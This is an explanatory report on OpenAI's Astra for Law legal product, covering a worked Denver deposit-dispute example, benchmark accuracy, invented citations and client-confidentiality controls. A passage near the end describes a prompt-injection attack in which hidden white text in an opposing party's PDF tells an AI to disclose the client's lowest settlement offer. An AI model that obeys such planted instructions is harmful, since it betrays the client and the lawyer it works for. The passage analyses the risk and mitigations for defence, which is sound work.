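In its launch post, OpenAI described legal research as going "from facts to a supported answer". The Denver tenant's dispute illustrates how the parts of Astra for Law might do that. The law and cases in this example are invented. OpenAI has described the index and the instructions for analysis and writing, but the steps connecting them are inferred from how retrieval systems usually work.

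Suppose the tenant signed her lease in 2022 and moved out on 31 July 2026, and the landlord kept $1,100 of her deposit for repainting. In June 2026 Colorado's legislature had amended the deposit statute to forbid charges for paint more than three years old, effective 1 July. The lawyer gives ChatGPT the dates, the landlord's letter and the lease clause, and asks whether the tenant can get her money back.

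The model first identifies the legal issues in the facts. The obvious one is whether faded paint counts as ordinary wear. The lawyer did not ask whether the June amendment applies to a lease signed four years earlier, but a good answer also needs to consider that. OpenAI's instructions for legal analysis would presumably help here, though this is an inference.

Next, the model searches the index. It might look for the Colorado statute, then for cases about paint and deposits, and then for decisions on whether new housing laws apply to old leases. OpenAI has said that the model can search the index, but how it writes its searches and how the software ranks the results are inferred. The index matters here because the amendment came after the model's knowledge cutoff, so a model answering from memory would confidently apply the old statute.

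Suppose the search returns the amended statute and three decisions. The model opens them and looks for the passages that answer each issue, though this step is also inferred. It has to find the court's ruling, because an opinion may describe the landlord's argument at length before rejecting it, and a careless person or model can quote that argument as the ruling.

The model then works out which of the decisions bind the Denver court. The name of the court settles much of this:

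| Invented source | Status in a Denver trial court | What the lawyer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit statute, amended in June 2026 | Binding, if it applies to this lease | Whether the amendment covers leases signed before July |
| Colorado Supreme Court, 2011: faded paint can be damage | Binding on the old statute | Whether the amendment displaced it |
| Colorado Court of Appeals, published in 2019: a new housing law applied to an existing lease | Binding on trial courts | Whether that law's wording was similar |
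| Utah Supreme Court, 2021: faded paint is ordinary wear | Persuasive only | Whether Utah's statute is similar enough to help |

This sorting is also inferred, and the lack of a citator could cause errors here. The 2011 decision comes from the state's highest court and no later court has overruled it, so a model that ranked cases only by court would put it first. But the legislature may have changed the rule the decision applied. The model can detect this by comparing the dates and reading the amendment. A citator would ideally flag the problem even if the model missed it.

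Finally, the model writes a memo. It might say that the tenant has a strong claim if the amendment applies, that the 2019 decision supports applying it, and that if it doesn't apply, the 2011 decision is the landlord's best authority. OpenAI has said that Astra for Law includes instructions for legal writing, and the memo should link each point to its source. The lawyer still reads the statute and all three decisions, checks them in a citator, and decides whether it is worth suing over $1,100.

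### Who could use it at launch

At first OpenAI gave Astra for Law only to selected law firms, through a programme called Trusted Access. Their lawyers used it in ChatGPT and in Codex. Codex is an agent that began as a tool for programmers, but it can also work through a folder of legal documents such as leases. Firms with technical staff can also use it to build their own software.

Companies such as Harvey and Legora had to wait for the API, which lets one company's software use another's model. They could not open ChatGPT accounts and resell the output, because OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Enterprise forbid customers to resell access or use ChatGPT to power services for third parties.

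Harvey was already using the general model, GPT-6 Astra, through the API. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story from 23 September, described Harvey using it to draft from court information, firms' documents and case-law research. Harvey supplied its own legal context, as it had for years. Astra for Law would also give it OpenAI's legal setup, but that setup is more valuable to a small software company without a legal library than to Harvey.

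OpenAI turned GPT-6 Astra off by default in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces at launch and made it available gradually, so administrators also had some control over access. Law firms are used to this kind of control, since many test new software with a small group before giving it to every lawyer.

### The November version and the position in early December

OpenAI released an updated Astra for Law on 17 November, two months after the original launch. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) called it the "latest model configuration", published new test scores and opened access requests to all ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

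The update almost certainly runs on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released that model on the same day, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as the company's new frontier model. The web address of the legal announcement also contains the number 6.2. At the first launch, OpenAI had linked Astra for Law to advances in its frontier models.

| | At launch, 17 September | Early December |
|---|---|---|
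| Underlying model | GPT-6 Astra | Almost certainly GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Access in ChatGPT | Selected law firms | Any ChatGPT Enterprise customer can request it |
| Access through the API | Promised for later | Unclear |
| Price of Astra for Law | By inquiry to OpenAI's legal sales team | Unclear |
| General model's price per million tokens | $10 input, $50 output | $8 input, $40 output |
| Countries where firms can use it | Unclear | Unclear |

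The November change considerably widened who could request access, but it did not guarantee acceptance, and it left out lawyers without an Enterprise account. Relatively few law firms had been using or exploring ChatGPT Enterprise before the launch, and small practices are less likely to buy a product meant for large organisations. If the tenant's lawyer practises alone, she could pay for an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and connect it to CourtListener, but she would not get OpenAI's legal index or instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra itself was less restricted. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans, which individuals can buy, received it on the first day.

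OpenAI also opened access beyond law firms to companies' own legal departments. A company that already had ChatGPT Enterprise for its engineers or sales staff could now ask for the legal version without adding a new supplier.

The general model's price is only a rough guide to what a firm would pay. OpenAI may charge for Astra for Law by the user, by usage or as part of a larger contract, and prices usually vary by customer when a product is sold through a legal sales team. A software company paying by the token would spend about $1.04 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices to process a 90,000-word case file and generate a 1,500-word memo, down from $1.30 at GPT-6 Astra's.

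The new model also seems to need fewer tokens. According to OpenAI, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, and cost less than a third as much to run. If OpenAI calculated the costs from its list prices, which are 20% lower for the new model, the model must have used less than half as many tokens. The saving may be smaller in legal research, where much of the cost comes from reading long documents that a model can't safely skip.

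The more practical geographic limit is which countries' law the index covers. A London firm with access could use the product for a question about New York law but not for one about English law.

Frequent updates also create work for firms. If a firm spent October testing Astra for Law on its own cases, its results applied to the first version, which was outdated by late November. Software companies can sometimes avoid this by choosing a snapshot, a fixed version of a model whose behavior stays consistent. It is unclear whether lawyers using Astra for Law in ChatGPT can do the same. A new version may well be better on average but still get wrong a kind of question that the old one got right, so a careful firm would keep a set of its own questions with known answers and rerun them after each update.

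## How accurate its legal research is

In OpenAI's main test, Astra for Law answered 54.0% of 200 US legal research questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the same underlying model with ordinary web search, answered 38.7% correctly. Both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort, according to Riley.

The questions came from Legal Research Bench, which the San Francisco company Vals AI built to compare AI models. An answer passes only if it includes everything the attorneys who wrote the question thought essential. The 46% of answers that failed could therefore range from badly wrong to nearly complete.

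### How Vals AI writes and grades the questions

Fifteen practising US attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the work at about four attorney-hours per question. The attorneys invented new facts for each question so that a model could not recall the answer from its training. They left out questions of strategy and judgement because reviewers had to be able to agree on a correct answer. Where the law might change, they specified the date as of which the question should be answered.

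In one published question, a Virginia haulage company chose two refrigerated trailers, which a finance company bought from the manufacturer and leased to the haulier. Then the compressors failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt and the haulier stopped paying. The question is whether the haulier can stop paying, and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. Answering it well requires recognising that this is a finance lease, under which a business generally must keep paying even if the goods break down.

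Each question has a rubric, a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Rubrics average 9.4 items, and each item is worth one, two or three points. Suppose the attorneys had written this short rubric for the Denver tenant's dispute, using the same invented law as before:

| Required item | Points | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant can probably recover the $1,100 | 3 | Yes |
| The amended deposit statute is the main authority | 2 | Yes |
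| The 2019 appeals decision supports applying it to her 2022 lease | 2 | Yes |
| The 2011 Supreme Court decision helps the landlord if the amendment doesn't apply | 1 | No |

The answer earns seven of the eight points, so its weighted score is 87.5%, but under the all-pass rule it scores zero. According to the benchmark's results page, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Vals AI treats the all-pass rate as its main result because a partly correct answer can look sound while omitting a critical point. The two measures differ widely in practice. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a weighted score of 85.4% but an all-pass rate of 42.9%.

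An answer also fails if any web address it cites is invalid or doesn't lead to the authority the answer names. On the trailer question, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight real authorities but failed because it missed one rubric item. Kimi K2.6 met every rubric item but failed because it cited nothing.

OpenAI's 54.0% is almost certainly an all-pass rate. GPT-6 Astra's 38.7% in the same test is close to the 39.4% all-pass rate that Vals later measured for it, and weighted scores are usually much higher.

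Vals grades the answers with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, which is awkward because OpenAI's products are among those tested. Drozdov and colleagues checked the grader against three attorneys on 341 rubric items. It agreed with the attorneys' majority view 87.4% of the time, compared with an average of 83.4% for the attorneys themselves, and was slightly too strict overall. The researchers concluded that it didn't favour OpenAI's models, since it agreed with the attorneys least often on those models' answers. That argument is incomplete, because the grader could have disagreed with the attorneys by being too lenient.

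### How large the improvement is

The gain from 38.7% to 54.0% is 15.3 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. In a set of 200 questions, that is about 31 more complete answers.

A different set of 200 questions would have produced a somewhat different gap. If the two systems had answered separate random samples, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200 + 0.387 × 0.613 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

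Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9.7 points, so the 95% range is roughly 6 to 25 points. An improvement is very likely, but its size is uncertain.

That range is probably too wide, because both systems answered the same questions. Drozdov and colleagues found that models tended to pass and fail the same questions, with a correlation of 0.40. If that also holds for OpenAI's two systems, the range narrows to about 8 to 23 points.

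A modest improvement in thoroughness can produce a gain of this size in the all-pass rate. Suppose every question had 9.4 rubric items and a model had the same, independent chance of meeting each one. It would need to meet about 90% of the items to pass 38.7% of questions, and about 94% to pass 54%. Real rubric items are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 38.7%, doesn't match a whole number of questions out of 200, since it works out to 77.4. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, as 232 passes in three runs of 200 questions would give 38.7%. Or it may have dropped a question, as 77 out of 199 also rounds to 38.7%. Averaging would be good practice because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Vals ran each model only once per question for its paper.

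The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Vals divides the benchmark into five public questions, 200 validation questions that companies can license, and 208 private test questions. OpenAI used the validation questions. A company that has the questions can keep revising its instructions until its score rises, and some of that improvement may not carry over to new questions. This can happen without intent to cheat, and there is no evidence of whether or how much it affected OpenAI's result. Vals bases its published rankings only on the private questions to prevent this.

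### Finding the right cases and passages

Both systems use the same model, so the gain presumably comes from what OpenAI added. OpenAI also measured how well each system found sources. Riley reported that on questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases, which are presumably the cases the attorneys had listed for a correct answer.

The practical value of that gain depends on what share of the reference cases GPT-6 Astra found, which is unclear. If it found 50 of every 100, Astra for Law found 62 and still missed more than a third. If it found 80, Astra for Law found about 99.

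On a separate set of audited questions, Astra for Law retrieved up to 54% more of the target passages from the correct opinions. This figure is unrelated to the 54% pass rate. "Up to" means it is the best of several results, so the typical gain was probably smaller. The test is useful because a system can find the right opinion and still quote the losing side's argument as the ruling.

Models do much worse on this benchmark without access to sources. When Drozdov and colleagues removed all search tools from 13 models, the average all-pass rate fell by 22.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 42.9% to 8.7%. A lawyer who asks a chatbot a difficult legal question with search turned off will probably get a poor answer, however good the model is.

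More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in the paper with about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and had a pass rate of only 15.5%. The stronger models spent more of their effort reading and checking authorities instead of repeating searches.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from OpenAI's index and how much from its instructions. Vals gives every model it tests access to CourtListener, the database that supplies the index's case law, yet GPT-6 Astra passed only 39.4% of Vals's questions, almost the same as its score with web search alone in OpenAI's test. A case-law database by itself therefore seems to have added little for this model, and the gain may come more from how OpenAI combined sources or told the model to use them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different questions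 and may have used different levels of reasoning effort.

### What a failed question means for a lawyer

Some failures are minor, but across the 13 models in the paper, about 41% of failed answers missed at least one three-point item, the kind the attorneys used for the central legal conclusion. If Astra for Law's failures followed the same pattern, about 19% of all its answers would miss something that important (41% of the 46% that failed). The true figure may be lower, because a smaller share of a better model's failures may be serious. The one- and two-point items can also matter, since many require a particular statute, rule or controlling case.

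A lawyer who doesn't check an answer has no good way to tell whether it is correct, because failed answers can be as fluent and well organised as correct ones. If a case raises three questions of this difficulty and each answer has a 54% chance of being complete, all three will be complete only about 16% of the time. She may therefore give a client wrong advice even if she uses the product only a few times on each case.

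Checking the cited sources is necessary, but it catches only some of these errors. The Denver lawyer can open the amended statute and the 2019 decision and confirm that both support her client. She won't find the missing 2011 decision that way, because the answer doesn't mention it, and the landlord's lawyer may be the first to bring it up. To find omissions, she has to do some research of her own, for instance by looking up later cases that cite the statute and reading the other side's arguments in them.

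She can still save time, because even an incomplete answer may identify the right statute and most of the cases. But she will spend some of the time she saves on reading, because the models wrote much more than the attorneys did. The attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words, while answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320.

The risk also varies with the subject. In the Vals AI results for 5 November, the average score across all models ranged from 48.8% in health law to 15.9% in family law. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of the health questions and 18% of the family ones. Those groups had only 30 and 22 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a divorce lawyer should be more cautious than a hospital's lawyer. Housing is not one of the eight areas Vals tests, so the Denver lawyer has no direct guide.

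Every model in the paper did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as comparisons between states or conflicts between courts. The models passed 20.4% of these questions, compared with 29.9% of the others.

Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, which is a little surprising because the models had no citator. This result suggests that a model can often work out from later cases and statutes that a rule has changed. However, those questions are usually about the age or history of a rule, which gives the model a reason to check. In ordinary work, a question may give no hint of a problem, so a lawyer would still be unwise to skip the citator.

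Vals has not published an all-pass rate for lawyers on these questions, but in October 2025 it compared AI tools with lawyers on 200 other US research questions. According to Vals AI, that study gave partial credit, with half the score for accuracy, 40% for citing good authority and 10% for a clear and usable answer. Every AI tool, including ChatGPT, outperformed the lawyers, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The specialist legal products beat ChatGPT only slightly, although the market leaders did not take part. A score of 54% on a test this strict therefore doesn't imply that a junior lawyer would do better.

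### Rival models on the same benchmark

Vals had not listed Astra for Law on its public leaderboard by 5 November, but it had tested 91 general and specialist models on the 208 private questions. The table sets some of its results beside OpenAI's own:

| System | Who ran the test | All-pass rate | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Vals AI | 55.8% | $8.74 |
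| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Vals AI | 55.3% | $23.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max (Meta) | Vals AI | 55.3% | $0.59 |
| Astra for Law, September version | OpenAI | 54.0% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Vals AI | 48.1% | $21.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Vals AI | 39.4% | $10.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra with web search | OpenAI | 38.7% | Unclear |

The two sets of questions differ, but Vals divided the benchmark so that each part had a similar mix of subjects and difficulty. The scores are therefore roughly comparable, though not closely enough to rank systems a point or two apart. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is a single question.

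On this evidence, OpenAI's additions raised a model that was mediocre at legal research to about the level of the best general models. A firm that already used Gemini or Claude could expect broadly similar accuracy if it gave the model web search and CourtListener, which both models could already reach through connectors.

The 15-point improvement also looks larger because it is measured against the starting model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored almost nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Vals's test, so Astra for Law's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol would be about six points. GPT-5.6 Sol used about five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, so it may have read more before answering, though part of its lead could be chance.

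Cost and speed varied far more than accuracy among the leading models. Muse Spark 1.3 Max took just over five minutes per question and cost less than a dollar, while Claude Fable 5.1 took almost an hour. Even $23 is far less than the price of an hour of a lawyer's time, so a firm would probably care more about speed.

The November version of Astra for Law may be better. OpenAI called it a "top performer" on Legal Research Bench when it released the update on 17 November. The table above doesn't show which system was best by December, because Vals's results are from 5 November, before the update, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. GPT-6.2 Astra is almost certainly the model that underlies the update.

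### Longer legal assignments

In September, OpenAI said that Astra for Law also improved performance on "end-to-end legal workflows", tasks that run from the first documents to a finished product such as a contract, brief or memo. The size of that improvement is unclear.

OpenAI gave more detail about its tests for the November version, reporting that Astra for Law ranked first on Harvey LAB-AA and among the top performers on LAB: USCL, a brief-writing test that Harvey developed with a company called Grubel. LAB, or Legal Agent Benchmark, is Harvey's successor to the BigLaw Bench tests, on which the best models had reached about 90%. LAB-AA is a version by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. A task passes only if the work meets every item in its rubric.

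The top score on this kind of test can still be low. In Harvey's first results for the benchmark, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. It is unclear how many LAB-AA tasks Astra for Law completed, or whether OpenAI or Artificial Analysis ran that test. Some of the progress probably came from the new general model rather than the legal additions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra itself had set new highs on legal benchmarks.

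Vals runs another version of Harvey's test, in which models work with documents and spreadsheets but without internet access. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) shows Google's Gemini 4 Argon in first place on 30 October, with 27.1%. GPT-6 Astra was 24th of 33 models, with 7.1%, and cost $25.46 per task, the most of any model listed. Vals warns that these scores aren't comparable with LAB-AA, but they still make OpenAI's first place in November more surprising. A full account of what changed between the two versions would be useful to buyers.

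Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the rubric items in that test, even though it completed barely a quarter of the tasks. A partner might be happy with a draft that needs one correction, as long as she knows where to look for the error.

Lawyers may also see much higher scores for the same models. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%. Those tasks don't require a model to find the law and produce a complete piece of work, so the score is a poor guide to how much checking a research memo will need.

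Harvey and Legora also tested GPT-6 Astra when it came out, but they used the general model inside their own software, so their findings are only indirect evidence about Astra for Law. Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, called the model "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks and said it pointed out unsupported assumptions, but he gave no figures.

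Legora's staff gave the model 41 financial documents and asked it to check every figure in a company's draft accounts against the supporting records. They had planted four errors, including a £500,000 gap in a note about revenue, and the model found all four within minutes. It also completed about 50 more checks than the previous model, according to Artificial Lawyer.

This result is encouraging for a tedious job, but four errors make a small test. A model that catches only 80% of errors would find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Legora did not report how often the model flagged correct figures, and a lawyer has to investigate every false alarm. The task was also closer to accounting than to legal research.

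Legora measured an improvement of nearly 40% over the previous model on this task, but an average improvement of about 3% across all its legal tasks. The average is the better guide for a firm deciding whether to upgrade. Both companies sell products that use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI used their comments in its publicity.

### Invented citations

Many lawyers know about AI's mistakes mainly from court cases over invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

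The California case shows why checking that a case exists isn't enough. Only a few of the decisions in the brief were imaginary. Most were real but didn't contain the words the lawyer quoted, and some had nothing to do with his point.

Early legal research tools had similar trouble even though they searched collections of real legal documents. *Hallucination‐Free* (Magesh, 2025) reported that AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The hallucinations included false statements of law, claims that the cited source didn't support, and sources that didn't exist. One answer cited a nonexistent paragraph to support a claim about bankruptcy deadlines that was probably wrong. These tests date from 2024, and the tools and their underlying models have changed a great deal since.

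More recent evidence suggests that omissions are now more common than bad citations. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues, nearly 73% of answers failed, while 4.3% of all answers met every rubric item and failed only because of a source. The 4.3% includes answers that cited real authorities with a broken or incorrect link, so it is not a rate of invented cases. It also leaves out answers with both bad citations and other faults, so the share with any citation problem was probably higher.

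Because Astra for Law can search OpenAI's index, it should invent fewer cases than a chatbot without search. It may still misquote a decision, cite it for something the court didn't say, or add a case from the model's memory. It is unclear how often it does any of these, and a firm would learn more from measuring them separately than from a single "hallucination rate".

Software can easily look up every citation in CourtListener and compare each quotation with the text of the opinion. These checks would have exposed the fabrications in both court cases before anyone filed a brief. Deciding whether a genuine passage supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read enough of the opinion to understand what the court decided. The lawyer who signs the brief is responsible to the court for that judgement, whichever product she used.

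## Client confidentiality and legal privilege

A lawyer who uses Astra for Law is also accountable to her client for what happens to the information she enters. At launch, OpenAI promised firms "legal-grade" controls for confidential work, but that term has no settled meaning in law or computer security. Most of these controls were already available in ChatGPT Enterprise, and some protect clients only if the firm sets them up.

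### What the controls are

| Control | Type of protection | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| No training on client data | Contract term | ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers, by default |
| Limits on retention | Contract term for the API; largely a setting in ChatGPT | Zero retention only for API customers that OpenAI approves |
| No routine review by OpenAI staff | OpenAI's default, which a firm should get in its contract | ChatGPT Enterprise customers |
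| Encryption | Technical control | ChatGPT Enterprise customers; some can hold their own keys |
| Choice of storage region | Setting | ChatGPT Enterprise customers, in supported regions |
| Administrator permissions | Setting | ChatGPT Enterprise customers |
| Audit records | Technical control that the firm must connect to its own systems | ChatGPT Enterprise customers |
| Information barriers | Design work in progress at launch | Unclear |

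None of these appears to be exclusive to Trusted Access, the programme for selected firms.

The promise not to train on client data is the most straightforward. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Enterprise · admin controls* describes it as the default for ChatGPT Enterprise, and Vaquill AI, a legal AI vendor, found the same default in OpenAI's terms for the API. The promise matters because a model can occasionally repeat passages from its training data, which could put the Denver tenant's facts into a stranger's answer. A customer can opt in to training, so a firm should check that nobody has opted in on its behalf. The firm can't inspect OpenAI's training data and has to rely on the contract.

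Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't store a request or its answer after processing them. Riley reported this protection only for eligible firms using the API. The first firms used the product in ChatGPT and Codex, so zero retention probably gave them little protection at first.

ChatGPT has to store conversations for lawyers to return to them. A firm's administrators can decide how long to keep them, and OpenAI usually commits to removing deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. For API customers without zero retention, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, according to Vaquill AI. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or someone else. Customers approved for zero retention get it only for some API functions, and it is unclear whether searches of the legal index will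 qualify.

OpenAI also excludes ChatGPT Enterprise use from human review by default. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI запустила юридическую конфигурацию Astra for Law*, called this "eyes-off" mode and took it to mean that OpenAI's staff have no access to lawyers' questions. That is probably too strong, because a default can have exceptions. Under OpenAI's terms for stored API data, which the tracking site ConductAtlas captured in July 2026, authorised employees can access the data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and some outside contractors can also access it. A firm should ask which of these exceptions apply to Astra for Law in ChatGPT, and whether it would find out if someone read its files.

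Anthropic makes more specific commitments to lawyers. It says that a person can read retained content only after an automated system flags it, and that two people must approve before anyone reads regulated kinds of data. Some customers can also retrieve a log of every time a person read their content.

Automated checks may flag innocent legal work, since a defence lawyer's files can describe fraud or violence in detail. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reported that when OpenAI's system detects a risk, the company receives a signal about the type of activity. A customer that wants to appeal would have to share relevant information with OpenAI. A law firm might therefore have to ask a client for permission to show OpenAI material that zero retention was meant to keep from it.

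Encryption protects stored files from a thief, but OpenAI's servers have to decrypt a document before the model can process it. Customers who hold their own keys can later cut off access to stored data, but they can't avoid this decryption. Even if a customer chooses the country where its files are stored, OpenAI may run the model in another. If a client insists that its data stay in the United States, the firm needs to know where OpenAI stores the data and where it processes it.

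Administrators decide which lawyers can use which features. Connectors to other software are off by default. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Enterprise Guide* recommends limiting Codex and ChatGPT's agent mode to a small group first because they act with the most autonomy. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also let administrators restrict the websites and desktop programs the model can use, and control uploads and downloads.

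These permissions are a poor substitute for a proper information barrier, which overrides every other permission. According to IntuitionLabs, a user who belongs to several groups gets every permission that any of them has. Suppose a new lawyer used to represent the Denver landlord, and the firm must keep him away from the tenant's case. Removing him from the group working on that case isn't enough if he also belongs to a general property group that can open the case folder.

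Latham & Watkins was working with OpenAI on designing such barriers, and on permissions and clients' own instructions, so OpenAI probably did not have a finished system at launch. Google had already promised to apply firms' existing barriers in its own legal product. The problem is harder for tasks that require searching across clients, such as checking for conflicts of interest. According to OpenAI (2026), the Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin was already using OpenAI's tools to speed up these checks.

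A firm can also check afterwards who asked what, using time-stamped records of conversations, uploaded files and ChatGPT's saved memories from OpenAI's Compliance API. OpenAI keeps these records under a separate policy from the chats, so a firm that wants them for longer has to export them. They are useful for investigating a leak, but they are also another copy of client material to protect, and an opponent may ask for them in a lawsuit.

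### One email from upload to deletion

Suppose the tenant tells her lawyer by email that she would accept $600 of the $1,100 deposit, and that her son once drew on a bedroom wall. The lawyer uploads the email to ChatGPT Enterprise and asks for a letter to the landlord. OpenAI has not described every step that follows, so parts of this account are inferred from how such systems usually work.

The email travels to OpenAI over an encrypted connection, and the main risk at this point is a mistake by the lawyer. She might use a personal ChatGPT account on her phone, where the firm's contract and settings don't apply, or upload the whole correspondence when one message would be enough.

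OpenAI's servers decrypt the text and give it to the model. The model's parameters don't change, but ChatGPT's memory feature, if it is on, might save the $600 figure and bring it into a later conversation. The model could also put the figure in the letter. That would be far worse for the tenant than a copy on OpenAI's servers, and no retention policy would prevent it, so the lawyer has to read the letter before she sends it.

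The model then searches for Colorado law. Searches of OpenAI's own index presumably stay on OpenAI's systems, but a web search may send the query to an outside company. A query mentioning the landlord's name, the address and the child's drawing would reveal details of the client's case, and "Colorado deposit wall damage ordinary wear" would find the same law without them. Firms should test whether Astra for Law leaves such details out of its searches.

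If the lawyer uses the CourtListener plugin, Free Law Project receives her query. Another plugin might save the finished letter in the firm's document store. Each outside company handles what it receives under its own terms, so zero retention at OpenAI doesn't cover those copies. The document store plugin also needs to apply the lawyer's own access rights, because if it used one account for the whole firm, it could show her files from matters she must not see.

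Copies of all or part of the email may end up in the lawyer's mailbox, the ChatGPT conversation, the firm's audit records and its document store. Deleting the conversation removes only one of these copies. If she works in Harvey or a similar product instead, another company handles the email too. Vaquill AI points out that such a company may access the model directly or through a cloud provider, which affects whose retention terms apply.

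### Tests of leaks and hidden instructions

OpenAI used an internal benchmark to test how often GPT-6 Astra accidentally exposes confidential information, shares a dashboard too widely or deletes data while operating a computer in difficult business situations. GPT-6 Astra caused 89% fewer of these accidents than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't give GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 20 of every 100 tests, GPT-6 Astra would have failed about two and Claude Fable 5.1 about nine. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 80, GPT-6 Astra would still have failed about nine. OpenAI also counted leaks together with other accidents such as deletion, so the result doesn't show how much the model improved on confidentiality alone.

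OpenAI designed the test and ran it during training, so the tested version may have differed from the released one. The test used general business scenarios, and a model that withholds a sales dashboard may still disclose a client's lowest acceptable offer in a letter. A law firm could learn more by putting a few such secrets in invented case files and counting how many appear in the drafts.

Outsiders can also try to cause a leak through prompt injection. The landlord could send a PDF of repair bills with a line in white text instructing any AI that reads it to state the tenant's lowest offer in its reply. The lawyer can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may treat it as an instruction from her. Litigation is unusually vulnerable to this attack because lawyers have to read documents from opposing parties. If the model can also browse the web or send messages,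 it might pass the information on before the lawyer has seen anything.

It is unclear how often GPT-6 Astra follows such instructions. OpenAI said it had improved the model's resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, but gave no figure. The 89% result doesn't help much either, because OpenAI's examples were the model's own mistakes rather than attacks.

Even a low failure rate would be a concern, since an opponent can try many times. If the model followed one hidden instruction in 200, and each attempt were independent, an opponent who planted one in each of 200 documents would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

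Firms can reduce the damage from hidden instructions without knowing how often they succeed. ChatGPT and Codex can require a person's approval before the model takes a consequential action, and OpenAI found that extra confirmation and automated review improved GPT-6 Astra's results on its benchmark. A firm can also turn off plugins and web access while the model reads an opponent's documents, so that a hidden instruction can't make the model send anything out.

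### What bar authorities require

The American Bar Association's ethics committee issued its main guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The committee told lawyers to assess who inside and outside the firm might see a client's information before entering it into an AI tool. It also told them to read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy or consult someone who understands them.

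The committee was most concerned about self-learning tools, which use what people enter to improve later answers. It said that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool. The lawyer has to explain the particular risks and benefits, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. This applies even to a tool that only one firm uses, because the tool might reveal one client's secrets to a lawyer working for another client.

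ChatGPT Enterprise probably falls outside that consent rule, since OpenAI doesn't train on Enterprise customers' data by default. A firm can still create a similar risk without training. If someone writes a skill for deposit disputes and includes facts from old cases as examples, ChatGPT could repeat those facts to any lawyer who uses the skill.

The law firm Katten pointed out that the association's opinions are persuasive but don't bind state bars or courts, and the states differ. Florida's bar recommended in January 2024 that lawyers obtain consent before using any outside AI program in a way that discloses confidential information. North Carolina's bar was more permissive that November, saying lawyers could enter client documents into an outside AI program if they had satisfied themselves that it was secure enough. Illinois's regulator has also been sympathetic to treating AI companies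 like other vendors.

The tenant's lawyer could avoid most of this uncertainty by explaining the tool to her client and asking permission to use it. Large companies often set their own rules on AI when they hire a law firm, and these can be stricter than any bar's. A firm with hundreds of such clients needs software that can apply each client's rules, which may be why Latham included client instructions in its work with OpenAI.

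### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a vendor's promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence.

The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or API customers with zero data retention. The order therefore required OpenAI to keep a chat about a client that a lawyer practising alone on a Plus subscription had deleted, but not one deleted by a large firm with an Enterprise contract.

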